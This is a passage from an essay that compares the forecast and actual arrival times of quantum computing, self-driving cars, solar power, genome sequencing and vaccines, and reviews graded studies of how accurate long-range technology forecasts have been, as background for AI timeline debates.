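A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 but lose them when disturbed even slightly. Companies have a mixed record of predicting when their machines will be ready. In 2020 IBM promised chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023, and it delivered all three on time. Google hoped to perform a calculation that ordinary computers could not by the end of 2017, and announced that it had done so in 2019. Rigetti, a smaller company, said in 2018 that it would have a 128-qubit machine within a year, but more than three years later it announced one with 80 qubits. PsiQuantum aimed for a million qubits by about the mid-2020s, and later gave 2027 as the date for its first large machine.

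IBM succeeded partly because it promised more qubits, which are much easier to add to a chip than to make reliable enough for long calculations. The usual remedy for unreliable qubits is error correction, which spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The extra qubits bring extra errors, so error correction only helps if each physical qubit is already reliable enough. For decades, this requirement was the main reason to doubt that large quantum computers would work.

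In December 2024 Google showed with its Willow chip that error correction helps. Each step up to a larger arrangement of qubits cut the logical error rate by a factor of about 2.1. The largest arrangement used 101 physical qubits and made about 1.4 errors per thousand cycles. At the same rate of improvement, one logical qubit with one error per million cycles would need about 1,450 physical qubits, more than IBM's biggest chip had. Other designs need fewer. In November 2025, for example, the company Quantinuum reported 48 error-corrected logical qubits on a machine with 98 physical ones.

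Meanwhile, theorists have made the goal much easier to reach. A standard target is breaking RSA-2048, an encryption method that depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. In 2012 the best estimate was that this would take about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå cut the number to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney cut it to less than a million in 2025. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum published a design that needs fewer than 100,000. That is a 10,000-fold reduction in 14 years, all from theoretical improvements in algorithms and error correction. The qubits must still work together at low error rates for the whole calculation, which no machine of that size has done.

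Whether quantum computing is late depends on the forecast. In 2015 the cryptographer Michele Mosca put the chance that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048 at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. Nobody has publicly done it yet, as Mosca thought more likely. Since 2021 Google has aimed to build a useful error-corrected machine by 2029, and IBM has the same target year.

People who bought early quantum computers hoping for quick commercial results have good reason to be disappointed. But nobody knows yet how quantum computing will turn out, so it would be better to leave it off both lists of precedents for AI until the 2029 dates have passed.

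### Self-driving cars and the nines

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

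None of this happened on time. Waymo first offered driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, three years after Brin's date, and only in the suburbs of Phoenix. Ford stopped backing its robotaxi partner in 2022.

Karpathy, the former Tesla researcher, explains the delay in self-driving cars as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. Each added nine cuts failures tenfold, but in Karpathy's experience it takes about as much work as the one before. A system that gives an impressive demonstration may have only the first nine. He estimates that the team at Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years.

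Each extra nine of reliability matters because errors compound over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance of completing all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, it is about 90 percent. At 90 percent, it is about one in 40,000, although a single step would still look good in a demonstration.

Driving needs an unusual number of nines of reliability. About one American dies in a road crash for every 80 million miles driven, so a car as safe as a human driver can make a fatal mistake in only about one of every 80 million miles, which is nearly eight nines. A prototype that needs help every ten miles has one nine. At the pace Karpathy describes, the other seven would take roughly 12 to 18 years. This overstates the remaining work, since most of those interventions don't prevent a death, but it shows how a car could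 seem almost ready in 2012 and still need many years of development.

The multiplication also assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody can repair a failure. Waymo's cars can stop and get advice from a remote worker, which turns some possible failures into short delays. A company can also choose easier streets. Waymo began in places with wide roads and good weather, and mapped them in detail first, so it could sell rides before its cars could drive everywhere.

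Crashes and funding cuts also explain some of the delay. Uber stopped its road tests for months after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and it sold the unit in 2020. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. General Motors had spent billions of dollars on Cruise and stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Waymo continued to expand with funding from its parent company. As with fusion, investment seems to have been necessary but not enough, because several well-funded companies failed at the same task.

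By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week. That month it began taking public riders in four more cities, which brought its total to ten. Christiano had bet on ten cities by July 2023, so he was about two and a half years too early. According to Waymo's own comparison, its cars have about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do on the same kinds of road.

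Tesla is further behind. Its robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and the company began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Musk predicted in July 2025 that the service would probably reach half of the US population by the end of that year, but it fell far short.

Self-driving cars have moved from demonstrations to commercial service, but they are not widely used. In late 2025, Uber, which relies almost entirely on human drivers, handled more than 250 million trips a week worldwide, several hundred times as many as Waymo.

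## Why did solar power, genome sequencing and COVID-19 vaccines run early?

Each of these technologies beat at least one well-known forecast and missed others. Solar power grew far faster than the International Energy Agency projected in the 2000s and 2010s, but fell well short of what the US government hoped for in the 1970s. Scientists finished reading the human genome two years early, though the medical benefits took much longer than promised. The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived months before most experts expected, but there is still no vaccine against HIV.

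### Solar power and the energy agency's outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Each one projects how much solar capacity the world will add, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, although solar panels reach their full output only in strong sun.

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted these projections against actual installations. He used outlooks from 13 of the previous 16 years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017). Installations climb steeply, while each projection branches off and stays nearly flat. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest data but hardly changed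 the trend it expected from then on. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this chart to argue against people who expect AI progress to level off.

In its outlooks from 2002 to 2010, the agency expected the world to add 1 to 5 GW of solar in 2015. The world added about 50 GW that year, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's journalism site, Unearthed. In 2017 the world added 97 GW. The agency's main scenario the next year had annual additions falling to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

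By 2025 the world was adding more than 600 GW of solar capacity a year. The agency first counted 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The industry group SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The counts differ partly because some analysts measure what the panels can produce and others measure what reaches the grid after conversion.

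The agency's scenarios overestimated nuclear power during the same period, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). The agency seems to have underestimated a new source and overestimated an old one because it expected the energy system to change less than it did.

### Were the outlooks forecasts?

The agency replied that its main scenario assessed where current and announced policies would lead and was never a forecast. In 2015 its head, Fatih Birol, defended the projections as reflecting the government support in place when the agency made them, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*.

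Good evidence supports this defence. The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written after the 2018 outlook, notes that China accounted for 75 percent of the growth in solar installations over the five years to 2017. In 2008 China aimed to have 1.8 GW of solar power by 2020, but by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW. A forecast based on the 2008 target could not have projected what China went on to build.

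It would also be inconsistent to excuse the 1976 fusion plan because Congress didn't provide the money, but not excuse the IEA when governments provided far more support than they had announced. Both sets of results depended on policy, which changed in both cases.

But policy explains only part of the error. The agency also published a more ambitious scenario, in which governments did much more about climate change and air pollution. Even in that scenario, the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India together would add only about 120 GW a year until 2030. *Why China's solar boom is slowing down* (Patel, 2026) reports that China alone added 315 GW in 2025 by its official count. The errors also ran in the same direction for well over a decade. After governments had raised their targets several times, a forecaster could reasonably have expected them to do it again.

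In April 2019, a group of scientists, investors and campaigners asked the International Energy Agency to change how it presented its scenarios. According to Axios' *IEA's reports spark a metaphysical debate over the energy future* (2019), the dispute was partly about whether the agency's outlooks reflect investment or influence it. If investors trusted the low projections, solar power might have grown even faster without them, although several experts rejected this idea.

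### The extrapolation that the agency rejected

The agency did calculate what would happen if yearly additions of solar power kept growing by 27 percent a year. They would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, which the agency thought would take construction on a scale never seen before.

The same calculation gives 97 × 1.27<sup>8</sup>, or about 656 GW, for 2025. The agency's latest count for that year is 634 GW, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026), a Norwegian article on the slowdown in China. The extrapolation that the agency had called unrealistic was within 4 percent of the agency's own count eight years later.

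That was partly luck, since growth was much less steady than the calculation assumes. The world added only about 140 GW in 2020. By SolarPower Europe's count, additions then grew by 85 percent in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025. They are falling in 2026.

| Projection | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEA outlooks, 2002 to 2010 | 1 to 5 GW in 2015 | About 50 GW |
| IEA outlook, 2018 | Declining to 90 GW a year by 2035 | More than 600 GW in 2025 |
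| 27 percent yearly growth from 2017 | 656 GW in 2025 | 634 GW |
| 27 percent yearly growth from 2017 | 834 GW in 2026 | 547 GW expected |
| BloombergNEF, December 2025 | 649 GW in 2026 | 556 GW expected |

BloombergNEF, a research company, cut its solar forecast for 2026 three times during the year. According to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026), the company's analysts wrote that most of their profession had seriously underestimated solar power for nearly two decades, but that in 2026 the forecasts proved too optimistic. China accounts for most of the change. In June 2025 it stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar farms, which now compete in auctions and sell their power on the open market. Midday prices have collapsed in provinces with a lot of solar power.

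The IEA had described this problem in its defence. Solar farms in the same region all produce power at the same time, so each new one lowers the value of the electricity from all of them. The agency expected this to make solar power less competitive in India once it supplied more than 10 percent of the country's electricity. In 2025 solar power supplied a little over 8 percent of electricity worldwide, and much more in some places. The agency correctly identified what would eventually slow solar power down, but expected the slowdown years too early and at a small fraction of the actual volume.

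The agency's 2025 outlook again forecast roughly flat additions, averaging 540 GW a year to 2035 under existing policies and 650 GW in a second scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The lower figure is very close to what the agency now expects for 2026. One year is not enough to show that additions have levelled off, and both the agency and BloombergNEF expect growth to resume in 2027, but neither expects it to return to its old pace. The agency expects 632 GW in 2030, less than a third of the 2,100 GW that continued exponential growth would have required.

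### Cost forecasts and the goals of the 1970s

Forecasters also underestimated how quickly solar power would become cheaper. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large economic models that governments use to study climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and none was as high as 6 percent. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year.

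Over ten years, a fall of 2.6 percent a year makes a system 23 percent cheaper, a fall of 6 percent a year makes it 46 percent cheaper, and a fall of 15 percent a year makes it 80 percent cheaper. Way and colleagues blame some of the error on assumptions that the modellers added by hand, such as a limit on how far solar prices could fall. Real prices later fell below several of these limits.

Way and colleagues got much better results by extending each technology's own record. Solar costs, for example, tend to fall by a fairly steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In a 2021 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Jing Meng, Way and two colleagues compared experts' cost forecasts for several energy technologies with forecasts from simple statistical models. The models did better overall, but both methods usually underestimated how far costs would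 fall.

Solar power became cheap through a cycle of government support and falling costs. Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity in 2000, which created a large market for panels. Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply it and learned to make panels more cheaply, and lower prices led more governments to support solar power. The IEA described this cycle in its defence.

A generation earlier, solar power had been a disappointment. In June 1979 President Carter set a goal of getting 20 percent of American energy from the sun by 2000, counting hydroelectric dams, wind and wood as solar. By that definition the share in 2000 was about 6 percent, roughly the same as in 1979, and solar panels supplied almost none of it.

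A law that Congress passed in 1978 set more specific goals. It aimed for American companies to produce about 4 GW of solar panels by 1988, and for the cost of an installed system to fall to $1 per watt by then. By 2000 the whole world had installed only about 1 GW. Allowing for inflation, large American solar farms reached the target cost in the early 2010s, more than 20 years late. Oil prices had fallen in the 1980s and the Reagan administration had cut solar research heavily, much as happened with fusion.

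Whether solar power ran early or late depends on which forecasts we compare it with. A writer in 1995 could fairly have listed it beside fusion as an energy source that was always a couple of decades away. Solar power has since moved from the late group to the early one, so today's groupings may also change.

### Reading the genome

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to read the human genome in 15 years for about $3 billion. In April 2003 its leaders announced that they had finished, more than two years early and for $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Competition from Celera, a company the scientist Craig Venter started in 1998, helped speed up the work. Celera promised to sequence the genome in three years, and the public project responded by bringing its own target forward to 2003.

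Finishing a 15-year project two years early is impressive, but much less surprising than what happened in solar power. The finished sequence also covered only about 92 percent of the genome. The rest is mostly repeated passages that the machines of the time could not put in order. Researchers didn't complete it until 2022, so if the goal was strictly the whole genome, the project was 17 years late.

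The price of sequencing changed more dramatically. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost at the laboratories it funds. It fell from about $95 million per genome in September 2001 to $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. Writers usually compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the cost of a genome had halved every two years, it would have been about $74,000 in 2022.

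Most of the difference comes from the twelve months after October 2007, when the cost fell 21-fold, from $7.1 million to about $340,000. From 2001 to October 2007 it had fallen about 13-fold, only a little faster than Moore's law. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* attributes the sudden drop to the arrival of "next-generation" machines. The older machines read a few dozen or a few hundred pieces of DNA at a time, while the new ones read millions of much shorter pieces. Short pieces are hard to put in order without a reference genome, but laboratories could now use the one that the Human Genome Project had published, so that slow, expensive project helped to lower the cost of later sequencing.

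The rapid fall didn't last. Sequencing a genome cost about $1,200 in late 2015, and the cost took more than six years after that to fall by a little over half, which is much slower than Moore's law. Someone who had extended the 2008 trend would have expected a genome to cost less than a cent within a few years.

It is also less clear that sequencing beat the forecasts of people who worked on it. In 2004 NHGRI began paying researchers to develop cheaper methods, aiming for a $100,000 genome in about five years and a $1,000 genome in about ten. NHGRI's records show the cost fell below $100,000 in 2009, on schedule. In January 2014 the company Illumina announced machines that it said could sequence a genome for $1,000, although the average laboratory took several more years to reach that cost. Sequencing improved very fast, but its funders had predicted the pace fairly well.

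### The medicine that came later

Politicians and scientists promised much more than cheap sequencing. When President Clinton announced the first draft of the genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. The next year Francis Collins, who led the public project, co-wrote a forecast in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that doctors would have genetic tests for the risk of up to a dozen common conditions by 2010. They would have drugs designed from genetic knowledge for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020.

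In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues tested one of these hopes. They checked whether 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease predicted which of about 19,000 women had become ill over 12 years. The variants added nothing useful to what doctors could already predict from factors like blood pressure and cholesterol, and asking about family history worked better than testing for the variants.

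The main reason was that the inherited risk of most common diseases turned out to be spread over hundreds or thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. Many researchers had expected a modest number of common variants to explain most of the risk of each disease. Predicting disease from so many small effects required studies of hundreds of thousands of people, and choosing a drug target from among the variants is still difficult.

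Some of the promised medicine has arrived. Doctors routinely sequence tumours to choose cancer drugs, and in late 2023 regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. But scientists had known the genetic cause of sickle-cell disease since the 1950s, so the delay had little to do with reading DNA. Developers had to find a safe way to change the cells and then test it on patients for years. Making one step 100,000 times cheaper doesn't make the whole process much faster when the other steps take as long as before.

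### A vaccine in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. *The race to create a coronavirus vaccine* (Jacobson, 2020) gives 10 to 15 years as the usual time to develop a vaccine and bring it to market. The record for an entirely new vaccine was about four years. Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, and the United States followed on 11 December.

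Many experts thought this was impossible. Anthony Fauci, the top infectious disease expert on the American coronavirus task force, gave the best-known estimate in March, saying a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months. Paton (2020), in *A coronavirus vaccine in 18 months?*, reported doubts that one could be made even that quickly. Two weeks later Business Insider's *A growing chorus of experts are deeply skeptical* (2020) warned that a vaccine could take years or might never be made.

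The table also uses spring 2020 forecasts from Thompson's (2020) *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* and UIRR's *How long will it take to develop a coronavirus vaccine?*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Fauci | 12 to 18 months | First US authorisation after 9 months |
| European Medicines Agency | At least a year | First EU authorisation in December 2020 |
| Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission president | On the market before autumn | First EU authorisation in December 2020 |
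| Oxford researchers | Emergency use by September | First authorised on 30 December 2020 |
| Moderna | Ready for front-line workers in 2020 | First authorised on 18 December 2020 |
| Sanofi | Possibly ready by late 2021 | EU approval in November 2022 |
| Robert van Exan, vaccine industry veteran | Approval in 2021 or 2022 at the earliest | Full US approval of the first vaccine in August 2021 |

Politicians' and the Oxford team's vaccine forecasts were too optimistic by a few months, and Sanofi's by about a year. Fauci's and the European regulator's were too cautious. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher, told Thompson that companies wrote their optimistic announcements for their shareholders. Moderna's, however, was correct.

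Van Exan's forecast looks wrong only if emergency authorisation counts as approval. He told Thompson that approval in 2021 or 2022 was "very optimistic", and the US regulator gave its first full approval in August 2021, which was also within Fauci's 12 to 18 months. Thompson had pointed out that essential workers might get an emergency vaccine before the end of 2020. The vaccines therefore beat the cautious forecasts by several months if the milestone is emergency use, but hardly at all if it is full approval.

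Mass vaccination came later than promised. US officials had said 20 million Americans would get their first dose by the end of December 2020, but only about 3 million did. By the end of 2021, people around the world had received roughly nine billion doses, yet fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any.

### Why it was possible

Vaccine developers had a head start from research on SARS and MERS, two earlier diseases also caused by coronaviruses. The SARS virus is about 80 percent identical to the one that causes COVID-19. Researchers already knew that the best target was the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. While working on MERS, they had also learned how to hold the protein in the right shape for the immune system to recognise.

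The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), which the body's cells use to make the coronavirus's spike protein. A company can design such a vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence, without growing the virus. Moderna and its government partners settled on their design two days after the sequence was published. But the idea was decades old, and scientists had spent much of that time finding ways to stop the mRNA from breaking down or causing inflammation. Counting from the first animal experiments, around 1990, mRNA vaccines took 30 years to develop.

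Developers then overlapped the phases of their trials and built factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Bill Gates said his foundation would fund factories for seven vaccines, although he expected to use two at most. Normally no company would do this, because most of the factories would be useless, but in a pandemic it was worth wasting a few billion dollars to save a few months.

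Governments took on much of the financial risk. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent more than $10 billion on developing, manufacturing and buying vaccines. By late April the US government had promised Moderna up to $483 million. Pfizer paid for its own development, but it had a $1.95 billion American order by July, and its partner BioNTech received money from the German government.

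Funding many candidates also made it more likely that at least one vaccine would work. Thompson cites a success rate of less than 10 percent for drugs that enter clinical trials. If each vaccine had a 10 percent chance and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 65 percent with ten candidates and 96 percent with thirty. The real candidates were not independent, since nearly all of them targeted the same protein, but the world needed only one or two to succeed. Some pessimists applied the success rate of individual drugs to an effort that included dozens of candidates.

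The pandemic made the trials faster. To find out whether a vaccine works, researchers have to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease. COVID-19 was spreading so quickly in the autumn of 2020 that 170 of the roughly 44,000 volunteers in Pfizer's trial had fallen ill by mid-November. Of these, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine, which means the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases. If the disease had been rarer, the same trial could have taken a year or more.

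Thompson thought nobody could rush the regulator's review, and expected it to take months. The US regulator took three weeks to decide on Pfizer's request for emergency use.

### The vaccine that never came

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that American scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She added that a vaccine should be "ready for testing in approximately two years", according to MIT Technology Review. The health official Edward Brandt estimated two or three years in an Associated Press report, which the Washington Examiner reprinted as *Probable cause of AIDS found*.

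Heckler's forecast was only about when testing of an HIV vaccine would start, but people often remember it as a promise of a finished vaccine within two years. The Spokesman-Review (2024) called Heckler "woefully wrong" about a vaccine coming soon. American researchers began their first trial in 1987, about a year later than Heckler had said and within Brandt's range. More than 40 years after the announcement, no HIV vaccine has won approval. One large trial found that vaccinated people may have been more likely to catch the virus, and the vaccine in the most successful trial reduced infections by only about 30 percent.

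HIV is a much harder target for a vaccine than the virus that causes COVID-19. It mutates so fast that a single patient can carry a huge variety of strains, and it hides inside the immune cells that would normally fight it. Almost nobody clears an HIV infection naturally, so researchers have no example of successful immunity to copy. Most people recover from COVID-19, which showed from the start that the immune system could defeat the virus. A lack of money doesn't explain the slow progress on HIV vaccines, since governments and charities spent well over half a billion dollars a year on them for much of the 2000s and 2010s.

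Vaccines are therefore a poor reference class for predicting a date, because the class includes one developed in eleven months and another that decades of work have failed to produce. But in the spring of 2020, people could tell which of these COVID-19 would probably resemble. Jacobson reported in April that experts saw nothing about the virus that would make a vaccine unusually difficult. Thompson noted that, unlike HIV, it didn't seem to mutate much and belonged to a familiar family. The virus's family was a more reliable clue than its apparent mutation rate, since new variants later weakened the vaccines' protection against infection. Even so, a few facts about the virus were a better guide than the average development time of all earlier vaccines.

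### Cheaper, bigger or faster

Most of these surprises were about the cost, scale or speed of something that already worked. Satellites were using solar power by the end of the 1950s, so the forecasters who underestimated it half a century later were wrong about how cheap panels would get and how many people would buy them. Frederick Sanger's team read the complete genome of a small virus in 1977, so by 1990 the question about sequencing the human genome was how long it would take and how much it would cost.

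COVID-19 vaccines are a partial exception. Van Exan was right to tell Thompson that nobody had ever made an RNA vaccine for humans, if that means an approved one, and mRNA might have failed. But vaccines would still have arrived early without it. By the end of 2020 Britain had also authorised the Oxford vaccine, which uses a modified cold virus, and China had approved one from Sinopharm made from killed virus, a method older than the polio vaccines of the 1950s. Nobody had made a vaccine of any kind that quickly before.

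By contrast, nobody has yet made a working HIV vaccine or fusion power plant, so examples like solar power are a better guide to how quickly existing AI will spread than to when someone will first build AGI.

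## Do technologies usually arrive later or earlier than forecast?

Forecasts of specific new technologies more than a decade ahead often fail to come true on time. In most of the sets of forecasts that researchers have graded, about half or more failed. But among the events that did happen, early and late arrivals were about equally common. The usual examples in the AI debate can't show how often forecasts fail or whether technologies tend to arrive early or late, because people chose those examples after seeing how they turned out.

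### Five examples from a hundred

Suppose 100 technologies had well-known forecasts, and each arrived either late or early. Whether 80 of them were late or only 20, a sceptic could list five late ones and an optimist could list five early ones. A list of five late technologies therefore proves only that at least five of the 100 were late.

The sceptic's five hand-picked cases don't help us tell whether 80 of the 100 technologies were late or only 20, since the sceptic was certain to find five late ones either way. If the sceptic had instead drawn five technologies at random, the chance of all five being late would be about 32 percent if 80 of the 100 were late, but only about 1 in 4,900 if 20 were. Five late technologies in a random draw would therefore favour 80 over 20 by about 1,550 to 1.

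Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) describes the same habit in arguments about forecasting itself. People cite a few old forecasts that look prescient to show that long-range forecasting works, or a few that failed badly to show that it doesn't. A better method is to take a set of forecasts and grade all of them.

### What the graded sets show

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. In 2002 Richard Albright graded 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes his method. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used about 300 forecasts they had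 collected for the US Department of Defense. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) used 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, including a novel.

| Grader | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | Less than half |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better from eight experts | About 45 percent |
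| Fye and colleagues | Technologies up to 10 years ahead | Date right to within 30 percent of the predicted wait | 38 to 39 percent |
| Fye and colleagues | Technologies 11 or more years ahead | Same | 14 percent |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | Tested, on sale or in use anywhere in the world | 76 percent |

Much of the difference between 14 percent and 76 percent probably comes from the grading rules. Under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was correct only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, so a very early arrival counted as a failure, just like a very late one. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early it came. They also accepted experimental systems and gave partial credit. When a forecaster had written that a technology might be possible if research went well, they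 graded the forecast as if it said the technology would exist.

Their judges were ten senior scientists working for the US Army, and both authors held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful. Still, the record is fairly good for forecasts made 20 or more years ahead. But it mostly covers demonstrations and early products, since a forecast about a weapon could count as correct even if no army had widely adopted the weapon.

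Wise found that forecasts of a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as reliable as predictions of change, so routinely doubting anything new would not have made forecasts noticeably more accurate.

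Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser admits that the wording is ambiguous, but thinks they expected about that share of the innovations by 2000. Slightly less than half of the forecasts came true.

### Late, early or never

Albright's test and the military one check only whether a technology existed by a certain date, so they can show how many technologies were late but not how many were early. A technology that arrived 15 years ahead of schedule counts the same as one that arrived just in time. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast were late or never came, compared with roughly a quarter of the military technologies.

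Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it. Mullins, who had also worked on the Fye study, found the same balance in forecasts made at least ten years ahead (*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, 2018). Mullins's set covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology, and the team could check 435 of its 761 usable forecasts.

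The measure leaves out the worst failures, so this result may not contradict the idea that technologies usually run late. Mullins calculated each error by comparing the forecast date with the date the event happened, which excludes forecasts of events that have never happened.

Suppose that of 100 events whose forecast dates have passed, 30 came early, 30 came late and 40 still haven't happened. Early and late arrivals are balanced among the 60 events that happened, but 70 of the 100 forecasts were too optimistic. The balance that Fye and Mullins found could therefore hold even if lateness is much more common overall, so it gives little reason to think that a technology nobody has built yet is as likely to arrive early as late.

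Fye and colleagues also found that expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. According to New Space Economy, a larger study by the same group in 2012 checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that extending numerical trends worked better than relying on opinion. In 2018 Mullins found that trend analysis beat expert opinion in the long-range set too. These results support extending AI's growth curves, at least over simply asking experts for a date. However, all three results come from one research group, and its members were unable to build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

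The results on how far ahead people can forecast are less consistent. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply for forecasts made more than ten years ahead. But in the later set, forecasts made more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those made ten years ahead.

### How strict should a grader be?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions show how much a score can depend on the grader. Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 as correct, or 86 percent. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions for the same year from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In one group, 42 percent of the verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", compared with 30 percent in a second group.

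Kurzweil did worse over a longer span. Volunteers graded 105 of his predictions for 2019, also made in 1999. According to Slashdot, 12 percent of their verdicts were "true", 12 percent were "weakly true", and more than half were "false". A grader who reads Kurzweil literally and gives no credit for near misses can score him even lower, at 4 correct out of 59 on Wikipedia's list of his predictions.

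The way a grader counts near misses can greatly change the success rate. If a set of forecasts has ten clear successes, ten near misses and ten clear failures, the rate is 33 percent when near misses count as failures, 50 percent when the grader leaves them out and 67 percent when they count as successes. None of these choices is obviously wrong. If a technology arrives a year late, the forecast was a failure for someone who bet on the date, but it may have been very useful to someone planning a career.

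Karnofsky (2022) took a more generous view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*. He commissioned Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Because they became famous for their stories rather than for being right, choosing them avoids the worst of the selection problem. Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose predictions were often detailed and far from obvious, but not by Heinlein, some of whose correct predictions were that nobody would invent things like time travel.

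Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to extract and grade Asimov's predictions from a single newspaper article. On the ten predictions that matched Arb's, the model gave the same score seven times. That agreement is reasonable, but because the scores differed on three predictions in ten, a gap of a few percentage points between two forecasters' success rates means very little.

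The larger problem is that nobody knows what a good score would be. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can score well by making easy predictions, and that these studies rarely compare the forecasters with a simple alternative, such as a poll taken at the time. He was not convinced by Fye and Mullins's comparisons with random guessing. A score of 50 percent could be excellent for predictions as bold as Asimov's but poor for predictions that most educated people would have made.

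### What the counts leave out

Graders can only score forecasts that are clear enough to check. In the 2012 study, researchers started with 2,279 forecasts and could check fewer than half of them, according to New Space Economy. Muehlhauser cites forecasts from 1964 that are almost impossible to grade. In one, forecasters predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they had to be. In another, they predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could describe a chess program or something nobody had built by then. The forecasts that can be graded are more likely to involve things people routinely measure, which may also be easier to predict.

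People also forget failed technologies. The four items that Albright's panel rated worst included human hibernation for months or years, and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Kahn and Wiener thought both very likely by 2000, but hardly anyone mentions them in arguments about AI. Fusion and quantum computing are on the sceptics' list of disappointments partly because people are still working on them. The list would be much longer if people remembered the abandoned technologies too.

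The graded sets have the opposite gap. Because they start from lists of predictions, they leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, agrees with the general impression that forecasts are far too optimistic, but lists railways, cars, computers and mobile phones as technologies whose success surprised the public and sometimes even their inventors.

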